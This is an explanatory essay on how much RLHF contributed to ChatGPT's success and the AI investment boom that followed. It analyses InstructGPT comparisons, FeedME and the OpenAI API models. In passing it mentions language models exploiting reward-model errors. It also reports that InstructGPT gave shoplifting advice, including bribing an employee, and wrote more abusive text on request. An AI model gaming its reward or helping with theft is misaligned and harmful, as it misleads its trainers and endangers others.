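# How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success and to the AI investment boom that followed

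## How a chatbot is trained, and what the counterfactual question asks

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It became one of the fastest-growing consumer products on record, and a surge of investment in AI followed. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that uses people's judgements of a model's responses to make the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

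Opinions differ widely on how much RLHF mattered. In the discussion under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called RLHF approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and the GPT-3 model of 2020. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, thought a chatbot trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Schmidt took a similar view to Christiano in a university lecture, *Chain of thought prompting, Instruction tuning* (2023), saying that in early 2022 OpenAI already had a model without RLHF that did basically what ChatGPT did, but no chat product around it.

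### From base model to assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text from websites and books. At each position in the text, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. To generate text, a program picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, is called a base model.

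Pretraining does not favor answering a prompt (the text a user types in) over continuing it in other ways. In January 2022, OpenAI illustrated the problem with a prompt to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. On a web page, such a line could easily appear in a list of similar exercises, so more exercises are a probable continuation. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that GPT-3 might go on with requests to explain climate change or the Big Bang to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 instead explains gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, but in neither version does it explain the Moon landing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a real output of the same type. When asked in French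 for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments.

A skilled user can get around this by putting two or three sample questions with good answers before the Moon prompt, which makes an answer the probable continuation. This is called few-shot prompting, and it works because the base model already has the relevant knowledge. But the user has to think about what kind of document the model is continuing, which few members of the public would do.

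Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes most of that burden. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, to write good responses to prompts. For the Moon prompt, a labeller might write that some astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket, walked around on it and came home. (This response and the sample responses and scores in the next two paragraphs are invented.) Developers then continue training the base model on the prompt and response together, using much the same next-token procedure as before. For InstructGPT, the GPT-3 derivative that Ouyang and colleagues describe, the labellers' responses covered about 13,000 prompts. After this training, the model normally continues a request with an answer, even for many requests that no labeller saw. When the examples pair instructions with good responses, as here, SFT is also called instruction tuning.

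The next stage collects preference data. The fine-tuned model produces several responses to the Moon prompt, and a labeller ranks them. One response might be accurate but full of phrases like "lunar descent module", another might be short and clear, and a third might wrongly say the astronauts landed on Mars. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Rankings cover what the model itself tends to write, including its recurring faults, while demonstrations show it what somebody else would have written.

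Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training raises the number for responses that labellers preferred and lowers it for those they rejected. The model might give the clear Moon answer 1.4, the jargon-heavy one 0.3 and the Mars one −2. Once trained, it can score responses that no human has read.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. The fine-tuned model receives the Moon prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. In 2022, OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The cycle repeats over many prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) without new human labels. A penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model keeps the model from earning high scores by exploiting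 the reward model's errors. According to Axios, InstructGPT's answer after this training began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw" and added that they sent the pictures back for everyone to see.

RLHF refers to fitting a reward model to human preferences and then using reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. Researchers first developed the method in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still treats instruction tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, in that order, as the canonical recipe, though the field has since added many other techniques. The same stages can also train a model to avoid harmful answers. If labellers rank a refusal above an answer that gives dangerous instructions, the model shifts towards refusing. InstructGPT's labellers mostly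 did not do this, because OpenAI had them prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data.

OpenAI's FeedME method falls between RLHF and supervised training. It fine-tunes a model on human demonstrations and on the model's own responses that labellers gave the top rating. It learns from human ratings but does not use reinforcement learning in the usual sense, though commenters under Christiano's post disagreed about whether repeatedly imitating top-rated outputs counts as reinforcement learning. "Preference-based training" is the broader term for any method that learns from preference data, with or without reinforcement learning. The claim that ChatGPT would have done fine "without RLHF" is much easier to defend if FeedME is still allowed.

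OpenAI (2022) applied the whole sequence to conversations to train ChatGPT. Trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI ran several rounds of PPO. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 family, which was stronger than GPT-3, and released the result as a free web page with a chat box. So someone who tried GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022 encountered a new base model, new supervised data, RLHF, a new interface and a new price all at once.

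### Three links between RLHF and investment

The counterfactual effect of a cause is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. RLHF's effect on the AI boom depends on how much RLHF improved the model, how much that improvement contributed to ChatGPT's popularity, and how much that popularity affected investment.

Researchers can measure the improvement fairly directly. They show judges two models' responses to the same prompt and compute a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judges prefer a given model's response. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Exam results for the later GPT-4 fit that description. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Schmidt, the base model averaged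 73.7% on multiple-choice exams, and the model averaged 74.0% after RLHF. Any effect RLHF had on ChatGPT probably came from making the model easier to use and better behaved, and a test of knowledge would miss nearly all of that effect.

Popularity is harder to attribute. In March 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought what mattered about ChatGPT was its usability, "both the RLHF and the interface to it", not the underlying model (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*). Altman doesn't say how much each contributed, so although people cite this remark in support of RLHF, a sceptic who credits the chat interface could cite it too.

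The links multiply, because each passes on only part of what reaches it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

- without RLHF, ChatGPT would have lost 40% of its lead in quality over earlier chatbots;
- 50% of its popularity depended on that lead, and the rest would have come anyway from the interface, the free access and the novelty;
- 30% of the extra AI investment in the following year depended on ChatGPT's popularity.

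Then removing RLHF reduces the popularity by 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which reduces the extra investment by 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Even if all three numbers were 80%, the product would be only 51%. Showing that RLHF greatly improved the model therefore doesn't show much about the boom, because the whole effect is small if any one of the three numbers is near zero.

Simple multiplication assumes that half the lead brings half the benefit, but public enthusiasm may not be proportional to quality. If a supervised ChatGPT had been good enough to astonish people, the missing 40% would have made almost no difference to its success. If it had been so erratic or offensive that OpenAI withdrew it within a week, the same 40% would have decided whether it succeeded at all. Such a threshold seems most likely in the step from quality to popularity, so the number for that step is the least trustworthy of the three.

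The shares for different ingredients also don't have to add up to 100%. A commenter under Christiano's post gives the example of two co-founders who would not have started their company without each other. Each founder's counterfactual effect is the company's whole value, so their effects sum to twice that value. ChatGPT's success could similarly have depended on both RLHF and the chat interface, in which case crediting the interface would not be an objection to crediting RLHF.

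### Which world without RLHF?

All of this depends on what one imagines in place of RLHF, and people who argue about it often have different substitutes in mind.

The most drastic counterfactual is a world in which nobody ever uses RLHF. It gives the largest effect, because it removes the method from every later product as well as from ChatGPT. It is also implausible, because, as Christiano wrote, RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He added that if people didn't adopt it, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well, in which case its absence would make little difference.

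In a more realistic alternative, OpenAI's researchers do something else between 2017 and 2020, and another laboratory, or another team at OpenAI, develops RLHF later. The result is a delay, whose length depends on how close others were to developing the method. Estimating that delay requires evidence of what other groups were doing and when, which win rates don't provide.

Another version of the question changes only the training method. OpenAI still launches the same free chat page in November 2022, on the same GPT-3.5 base, but with supervised training only. This version isolates the effect of RLHF most cleanly, and side-by-side comparisons of models provide direct evidence about it. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI would have been willing to launch that chatbot, or whether "supervised" includes FeedME.

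It is easy to confuse these worlds in an argument. Christiano's remark about good example dialogues concerns the supervised launch, while his remark that RLHF was coming sooner or later concerns the late arrival. Both suggest that the early research had a smaller effect, but either could be true without the other. RLHF could have been indispensable to ChatGPT but only a few months from being discovered by somebody else, or it could have been years away and hardly needed.

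### Pull-forward

If others would have done the same work later, a total effect in dollars is a misleading measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI investment is $100 billion a year and doubles every year, and that without the early RLHF work it would have followed the same curve six months later. Investment today would then be about $71 billion a year, so RLHF appears to add $29 billion. Two years from now, investment would be $400 billion a year with the early work and $283 billion without it, so RLHF would appear to add $117 billion, although its contribution would still be the same six months.

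The six months stay the same throughout. If I(t) is investment at time t, investment without the early work is I(t − Δ), where Δ is the pull-forward, or how much earlier a cause made something happen. Christiano proposed a version of this measure to Habryka when he suggested they discuss "moving how many dollars of investment how far forward in time". His wording allows for only part of the investment having moved. The measure doesn't work if the delay would have changed the curve's shape as well as shifting it, for instance by letting Google launch first or by pushing the launch into a year when money was harder to raise.

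Any estimate of how much RLHF sped things up must be consistent with the dates of actual events. OpenAI's API, which appears in the table below, is the paid service developers use to send prompts to its models.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 | Schmidt |
| January 2021 | An early InstructGPT enters the API | OpenAI |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the API's default | OpenAI |
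| Early 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model, the later base of ChatGPT, finishes training | OpenAI |
| Summer 2022 | OpenAI finishes GPT-4 and starts testing it | The Singju Post |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Schmidt |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The Singju Post |

Christiano guessed that if ChatGPT had not shown the public how good language models had become, the release of GPT-4 probably would have. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so if he was right, ChatGPT made the public aware about four months sooner. That estimate does not apply to RLHF, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF too, and a world without the method in November might well have still lacked it in March.

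## InstructGPT: how much RLHF added to supervised training

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues published the closest thing there is to a controlled test of RLHF. They had a team of about 40 contractors compare four versions of GPT-3: the base model, the base model with a few-shot prompt, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT, which had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Differences between the versions can't be due to a chat interface, price or publicity. The test is close to a comparison of ChatGPT with the same product launched with supervised training only, though it used GPT-3 instead of the stronger GPT-3.5, and contractors instead of the public.

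### Data for each stage

OpenAI's customers rarely typed instructions into plain GPT-3, so labellers wrote the early prompts, along with good answers. OpenAI trained a supervised version of InstructGPT on these and put it on the API's Playground, a web page for trying out models. Customers then began to send it instructions, which became the main source of prompts for the later stages.

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
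|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The number that came from customers matters more for the comparison, because the final test also used customers' prompts, taken from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Only 1,430 of the supervised fine-tuning prompts came from customers.

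### The reward model and the PPO objective

The reward model learns from pairs of responses, using this loss, which training makes as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = E_D\left[\frac{-\log \sigma(\Delta)}{\binom{K}{2}}\right], \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected. $D$ is the set of all these comparisons, and $E$ is the average over $D$. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, so $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. $K$ is the number of responses in a ranking, and dividing by the number of pairs, $\binom{K}{2}$, keeps long rankings from dominating. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability.

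The invented scores for the Moon landing answers were 1.4 for the clear one and 0.3 for the one full of jargon. The difference is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is 0.75, so the reward model in effect predicts a 75% chance that a labeller would prefer the clear answer. The loss for that pair is −log 0.75, or 0.29, if the labeller did prefer the clear answer, and −log 0.25, or 1.39, if the labeller preferred the jargon. With the larger loss, training changes the scores more to correct the error.

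PPO then adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\phi^{RL}$, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the supervised model it started from. Each gives a probability for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The first average is taken over customers' prompts and the responses that the model in training writes to them ($D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}$), and it increases with the reward model's score.

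The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model for drifting away from the supervised model. Researchers call it a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. If a response has 100 tokens and the model in training makes each of them twice as probable as the supervised model did, the log of the ratio is 100 × log 2, or about 69. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives a penalty of about 1.4, which would cancel the entire score of the clear Moon answer. Labellers gave poor ratings both to a small model trained with no penalty and to one trained with a penalty 100 times as strong.

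The last term, with $\gamma$ set to 27.8, rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text ($D_{pretrain}$) well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because PPO alone damaged some of GPT-3's abilities. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test with scores out of 100, plain 175B GPT-3 got 64.3 without sample questions. The supervised model got 57.7 and the PPO model 43.7. Adding the pretraining term raised the PPO model's score to 59.9. InstructGPT is the version trained with this term.

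Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both took little computing compared with pretraining. Training the 175B supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion operations per second for a day), and training the 175B InstructGPT took 60, about twelve times as much. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. A rival that could afford to pretrain its own GPT-3 could also afford the computing for RLHF, so any head start OpenAI had must have come from labelled data and experience. Long Ouyang, the paper's lead author, said his team had researched the method for a while before OpenAI commercialised GPT-3, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), an article from Scale AI, which supplied some of the labellers.

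### The order of the four versions

Labellers rated plain GPT-3 lowest. A good few-shot prompt improved it, supervised fine-tuning improved it further, and PPO gave the best results. The prompt was a serious attempt to get the most from the base model. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix to put before an instruction, and the team used whichever scored higher with the reward model.

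The 175B InstructGPT won these direct comparisons. FLAN and T0 here are additional copies of 175B GPT-3 that the team fine-tuned on two public collections of academic language tasks. The last column is calculated from the win rates.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 | 1.735 |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 | 0.895 |
| Supervised model | 73.4% ± 2 | 1.015 |
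| FLAN model | 78% ± 4 | 1.266 |
| T0 model | 79% ± 4 | 1.325 |

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 73.4% of the time over those of a version fine-tuned only with supervised training, and preferred the supervised version's about a quarter of the time. This comparison measures RLHF's contribution better than the 85% people usually quote, which compares InstructGPT with the original GPT-3 and so includes the effect of supervised training.

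### Splitting the gain

Comparing log-odds gives an estimate of how much of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 came from RLHF. The log-odds of a win rate $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is zero for an even contest. Unlike win rates, log-odds can be subtracted from one another, assuming that each model has a single quality score and that the difference between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. The reward model's loss is based on the same assumption about individual responses.

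Measured in log-odds, InstructGPT's lead is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735 over GPT-3 and ln(0.734/0.266) = 1.015 over the supervised model. The difference, 0.720, is the supervised model's implied lead over GPT-3, which corresponds to a win rate of 67%. By this calculation, supervised fine-tuning produced 41% of the gain and the training after it produced the other 59%.

Ouyang and colleagues compared FLAN, the supervised model and InstructGPT in all three pairings, so their results can be used to check the method. FLAN won 29.8% of its comparisons with the supervised model, which puts it 0.857 behind in log-odds. InstructGPT led the supervised model by 1.015, so it should lead FLAN by 1.872, a win rate of 87%. Labellers preferred it to FLAN 78% of the time. The T0 model won 26.8% of its comparisons with the supervised model, which predicts that InstructGPT would beat T0 88% of the time, but the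 measured rate was 79%.

The method also wrongly ranks prompted GPT-3 above the supervised model, because InstructGPT's lead over prompted GPT-3 (0.895) is smaller than its lead over the supervised model (1.015). The researchers found the opposite order, though the error margins overlap enough for chance to explain the discrepancy.

For both FLAN and T0, the two short leads add up to about one and a half times the long lead measured directly from the labellers' choices. Noise is a likely reason. Two labellers agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time, and random disagreement limits how large one model's lead over another can look. If the same thing happened with GPT-3, the two short leads in that chain should add up to about 2.57 instead of 1.735. The supervised model's lead over GPT-3 would then be about 1.55, a win rate of roughly 82%, and RLHF's share of the gain would fall to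 about 40%. The same correction puts the supervised model back ahead of prompted GPT-3, which matches what the researchers found.

So RLHF added roughly half of the gain in labellers' preferences. A more exact figure would be unreliable, because varying the 85% and the 73.4% within their error margins moves the uncorrected 59% anywhere between 46% and 74%.

### The 1.3-billion-parameter result

The best-known finding about InstructGPT is that labellers preferred its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to plain GPT-3, with 175 billion. This comparison measures the combined effect of supervised training and RLHF. Separating out what RLHF added requires a comparison with a supervised model of the same size.

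Ouyang and colleagues plot that result, without printing the figures, on a chart of how often each model beat the 175B supervised model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) use the chart to estimate how much larger a model would have to be to improve as much. A few-shot prompt improved GPT-3 more than making it 130 times larger would have. Supervised fine-tuning then added a gain equivalent to more than a further 30-fold increase in size, and RLHF added one equivalent to more than another 130-fold increase.

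By this reading, a 1.3B GPT-3 with a good prompt already did better than plain 175B GPT-3, and a 1.3B supervised model should have too, since supervised training improves on prompting. A 1.3B model therefore didn't need RLHF to beat plain 175B GPT-3, and quoting that famous result as evidence for RLHF credits the method with what supervised training, or even a good prompt, could do. The less famous result implied by the last factor of 130, that the 1.3B InstructGPT beat the 175B supervised model, is much stronger evidence for RLHF.

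These multiples exaggerate the improvement. Making plain GPT-3 larger did little to help it follow instructions, so almost any useful change looks equivalent to an enormous increase in size. Davidson and colleagues warn about this problem in general, and they call the preference measure for InstructGPT overly optimistic because reinforcement learning had trained the model to do well on exactly that measure. They found little or no improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT on many standard language benchmarks.

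### Was the supervised model a fair opponent?

The supervised model was at a disadvantage because the researchers labelled 2.6 times as many prompts for the reward model as for supervised fine-tuning, and the reward model's prompts were much more like those in the test. Many of the supervised examples were also variations on the same task. A labeller would write one instruction with several sample questions and answers, and OpenAI would make several training examples from it by choosing different samples.

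The demonstrations were also short. Labellers wrote their own prompts for nearly nine-tenths of the supervised data, and half of the responses to those prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, which is about one sentence. Customers mostly wanted longer responses, since about 57% of their prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A model trained on one-sentence answers will probably write poor stories, and RLHF would get the credit for fixing a fault that longer demonstrations could also have fixed.

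Other choices favored the supervised model, which would tend to shrink the measured effect of RLHF, though probably by much less than the poor data inflated it. The team trained this model for 16 passes over the data and picked the final version by its reward-model score, so it benefited a little from preference data. (PPO started from a different supervised model, trained for only two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.)

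FLAN and T0 are public datasets of academic tasks, such as classifying a film review or answering a question about a passage, with an instruction added to each task. OpenAI fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on each dataset, using about a million examples, roughly 80 times as many as the 13,000 demonstrations from its labellers. Labellers still preferred the model trained on the demonstrations about 70% of the time against FLAN and 73% against T0. Switching from a public dataset to OpenAI's own demonstrations therefore improved the supervised model about as much as RLHF improved it afterwards.

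Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Classification and question answering, which academic datasets favour because a computer can mark them, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Public datasets also lack the variety of real requests. Andresen reports that Long Ouyang told his Scale AI audience he suspected the diversity of customers' uses also explained InstructGPT's success with code and foreign languages, which the labellers had barely covered. When the host asked whether the training method was responsible, Ouyang wasn't sure.

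A later experiment used more equal amounts of data for the two stages. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) includes results from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tests for comparing training methods. AlpacaFarm has 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 instructions for preference data and another 20,000 unlabelled instructions for PPO. Human judges compared each model with text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's API models. The supervised model won 44.3% of the time and the PPO model 55.1%. Converting these rates to log-odds suggests that the PPO model would beat the supervised one about 61% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT. The base models, prompts and judges also differ between the two experiments, so unequal data may explain only part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that 73% is towards the high end of how often an RLHF model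 would beat a decent supervised one.

Even with better demonstrations, the experiment would not separate the effect of preference data from that of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used both, the supervised model used neither, and the researchers never tested preference data without reinforcement learning. They did suggest a way to do so, which was to train a model to imitate a subset of the responses in the comparison data. FeedME works much like this, and OpenAI soon sold models trained with it through the API. If FeedME would have been available without RLHF, the 73.4% is an upper limit on RLHF's contribution in this test, and the actual contribution may be well below it.

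### Who judged, and what they judged

The labellers were judging answers to customers' requests and had to guess from the prompt alone what each customer wanted. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. The labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but in the final tests OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. Someone trying a chatbot for fun might not share either set of priorities.

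Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it. The results also changed little when the team used prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3, even though those prompts should have favored GPT-3.

The choice of customers is a more serious problem for drawing conclusions about ChatGPT. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist, whose first members were its own employees. These users were developers and businesses with a task in mind, and only 8.4% of the prompts in the reward-model data were chat. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about long conversations. RLHF could well matter more there than in single answers, because a small fault can spoil everything that follows. It could also matter less,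 if users can correct a bad answer and carry on.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and harmful requests

The appendix reports the supervised model's scores at every size on TruthfulQA. This test has 817 questions about subjects on which people hold false beliefs, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The scores are the percentage of answers that an automatic grader rated both true and informative.

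| Model | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Supervised | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| PPO without pretraining term | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| InstructGPT | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |

At 175B parameters, supervised training barely raised the score, while RLHF more than doubled it. The supervised model gave true answers far more often than GPT-3 (51.5% against 28.4%), but many of those answers evidently gave the user no information.

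The size of RLHF's effect on truthfulness is doubtful, because Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, told the InstructGPT team that the automatic grader was overstating the PPO models' gains. Human graders found an improvement over GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues call small but significant. Even so, chatbot users would notice more truthful answers, and RLHF might deserve more than half the credit for them.

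RLHF had no such advantage on toxicity. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and had people rate how rude or disrespectful the continuations were. The supervised model's continuations were the least toxic, but raters also liked them least and found that they followed least naturally from the openings, so the model may have been writing very short or broken text. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, and about as toxic when it didn't.

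OpenAI also asked the models for "maximally biased and offensive language". On an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the 175B supervised model scored 0.256, plain GPT-3 0.285 and InstructGPT 0.400. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be abusive. This weakens one argument for RLHF's importance, that a chatbot with only supervised training would have been too offensive to keep online. RLHF as OpenAI practised it for InstructGPT would not have prevented that, and could have made deliberate misuse easier. OpenAI left training the model to refuse requests for later work.

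One of the paper's example prompts was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with a list of other questions, including "How can I get away with murder?" InstructGPT answered with a paragraph of practical advice, including bribing an employee.

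## GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's API before ChatGPT

OpenAI sold its customers a different InstructGPT model from the one that won those comparisons. The model they could buy was trained with FeedME, which uses labellers' ratings but no reinforcement learning. The first model in the API that OpenAI acknowledged training with PPO was text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. From March until then, customers could use the stronger GPT-3.5 base trained with FeedME, and the public took little notice. People who doubt that RLHF mattered much often argue that, because nearly the same model had been on sale for months without causing a craze, the chat page must have made the difference.

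### Five models and a hidden change of base

OpenAI described its training methods on a web page called "Model index for researchers", which it published at about the time it released text-davinci-003. ("Davinci" was its name for the largest size of GPT-3.)

| Model | In the API from | Base | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations |
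| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | None (it is the base model) |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO, starting from text-davinci-002 |

Between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, OpenAI kept the training method but replaced the base model with one that had also been trained on a lot of computer code. It did not announce the change, so customers thought they were using an improved GPT-3 for eight months, until the name GPT-3.5 appeared in the public model index. That December, researchers were still working out how the models were related. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, which summarises an essay by Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot, calls it "highly likely" that code-davinci-002 did not come from the original GPT-3.

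The secrecy probably helped RLHF's reputation. Habryka, arguing with Christiano about ChatGPT, guessed that OpenAI had made no major updates to GPT-3 before ChatGPT. On that assumption, RLHF would be the obvious explanation for the improvement. Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3, and the model index supports this.

### FeedME step by step

FeedME works like this:

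1. Labellers write good responses to some prompts, as for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
2. Models that OpenAI has already trained write responses to other prompts.
3. Labellers mark each of these responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality.
4. OpenAI discards every response that scored below 7.
5. It fine-tunes the new model on the labellers' responses and the surviving model responses together, using the usual next-token procedure.

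If three models explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old and their explanations are rated 7, 4 and 1, the new model is trained to imitate the first, and the other two are left out of its training data.

The fifth step is plain supervised training, but human ratings determined what went into it. There is also a close mathematical link to reinforcement learning. Let the reward $R(x,y)$ be 1 if a labeller gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a 7, and 0 otherwise. A simple reinforcement learning algorithm would raise the expected reward by changing the model $\pi_\phi$ in the direction

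$$\nabla_\phi\, E_{y\sim\pi_\phi}[R(x,y)] = E_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\right]$$

Responses with a reward of 0 drop out of the right-hand side of the formula. Each remaining term makes its response more probable, as supervised fine-tuning on that response would. If the responses came from the model being trained, the first update on the top-rated ones would therefore point in the same direction under either method.

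FeedME trains on a fixed set of examples from other models, whereas a PPO model keeps generating new responses and learning from their scores. FeedME has no reward model, so a labeller must read every response it uses. It can only exclude bad responses from training, while PPO can make a response less probable if it scores worse than expected.

Whether text-davinci-002 benefited from RLHF depends partly on which models wrote the top-rated responses it was trained on. *GPT is something really wide* describes FeedME as partly a "distillation" of the best completions from OpenAI's other models, which means training one model to copy another's output. When asked where the responses came from, Jan Leike said a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some of them were PPO models, text-davinci-002 learned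 part of its behavior indirectly from RLHF and would have been somewhat worse without it.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, has discussed whether it could have been made without such feedback. In *John Schulman*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether anyone could have done it with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", but not with one round of training on purely human-written data. He said a model has trouble fitting such data, even when it is very good, because the model might not be able to produce that kind of response itself. He would have wanted several rounds in which people edit the model's own outputs, a process that "looks a bit more like RL".

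This partly contradicts Christiano's view that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Schulman agrees that reinforcement learning wasn't necessary, but he thinks replacing it would have required people to repeatedly correct the model's own writing. FeedME is one easy way to get some of that.

For the older GPT-3 base, even labellers' ratings may not have added much. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 tasks by hand and had plain GPT-3 generate about 52,000 more instructions, along with answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result through OpenAI's service, without OpenAI's customer data or any labellers' ratings. In a sample of 200 generated examples, only 54% were valid in every respect, but GPT-3's score for overlap with reference answers on 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for text-davinci-001.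 In a human evaluation on 252 new instructions, the fine-tuned model came within 5 percentage points of OpenAI's.

### How text-davinci-002 passed for an RLHF model

For most of 2022, many outsiders mistakenly believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI used the name "InstructGPT" for the PPO models in its paper and also, in its documentation, for the FeedME models in the API.

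The best account of the mistaken belief that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF is *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post from November 2022. Its writer had talked for months with dozens of people about the model's oddities "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. The writer had also published an essay about the model's habit of giving nearly the same answer to a repeated question, and had blamed RLHF in the title. Eventually several well-placed sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model.

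The evidence had been public since January, when OpenAI wrote in a sidenote to its InstructGPT announcement that the API models used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI promised to describe the method in a later publication. It finally named the method in its model index, and a commenter posted the link under the correction.

Testimony about RLHF from 2022 can be unreliable because some people who praised it after using the API were responding to FeedME and to a new base model they didn't know about. The same confusion undermines the argument that RLHF mattered little because it had been available for most of a year and nobody cared.

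### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

OpenAI made text-davinci-003 by applying PPO to text-davinci-002, so comparing the two models roughly measures what reinforcement learning added to FeedME. The InstructGPT paper doesn't include this comparison.

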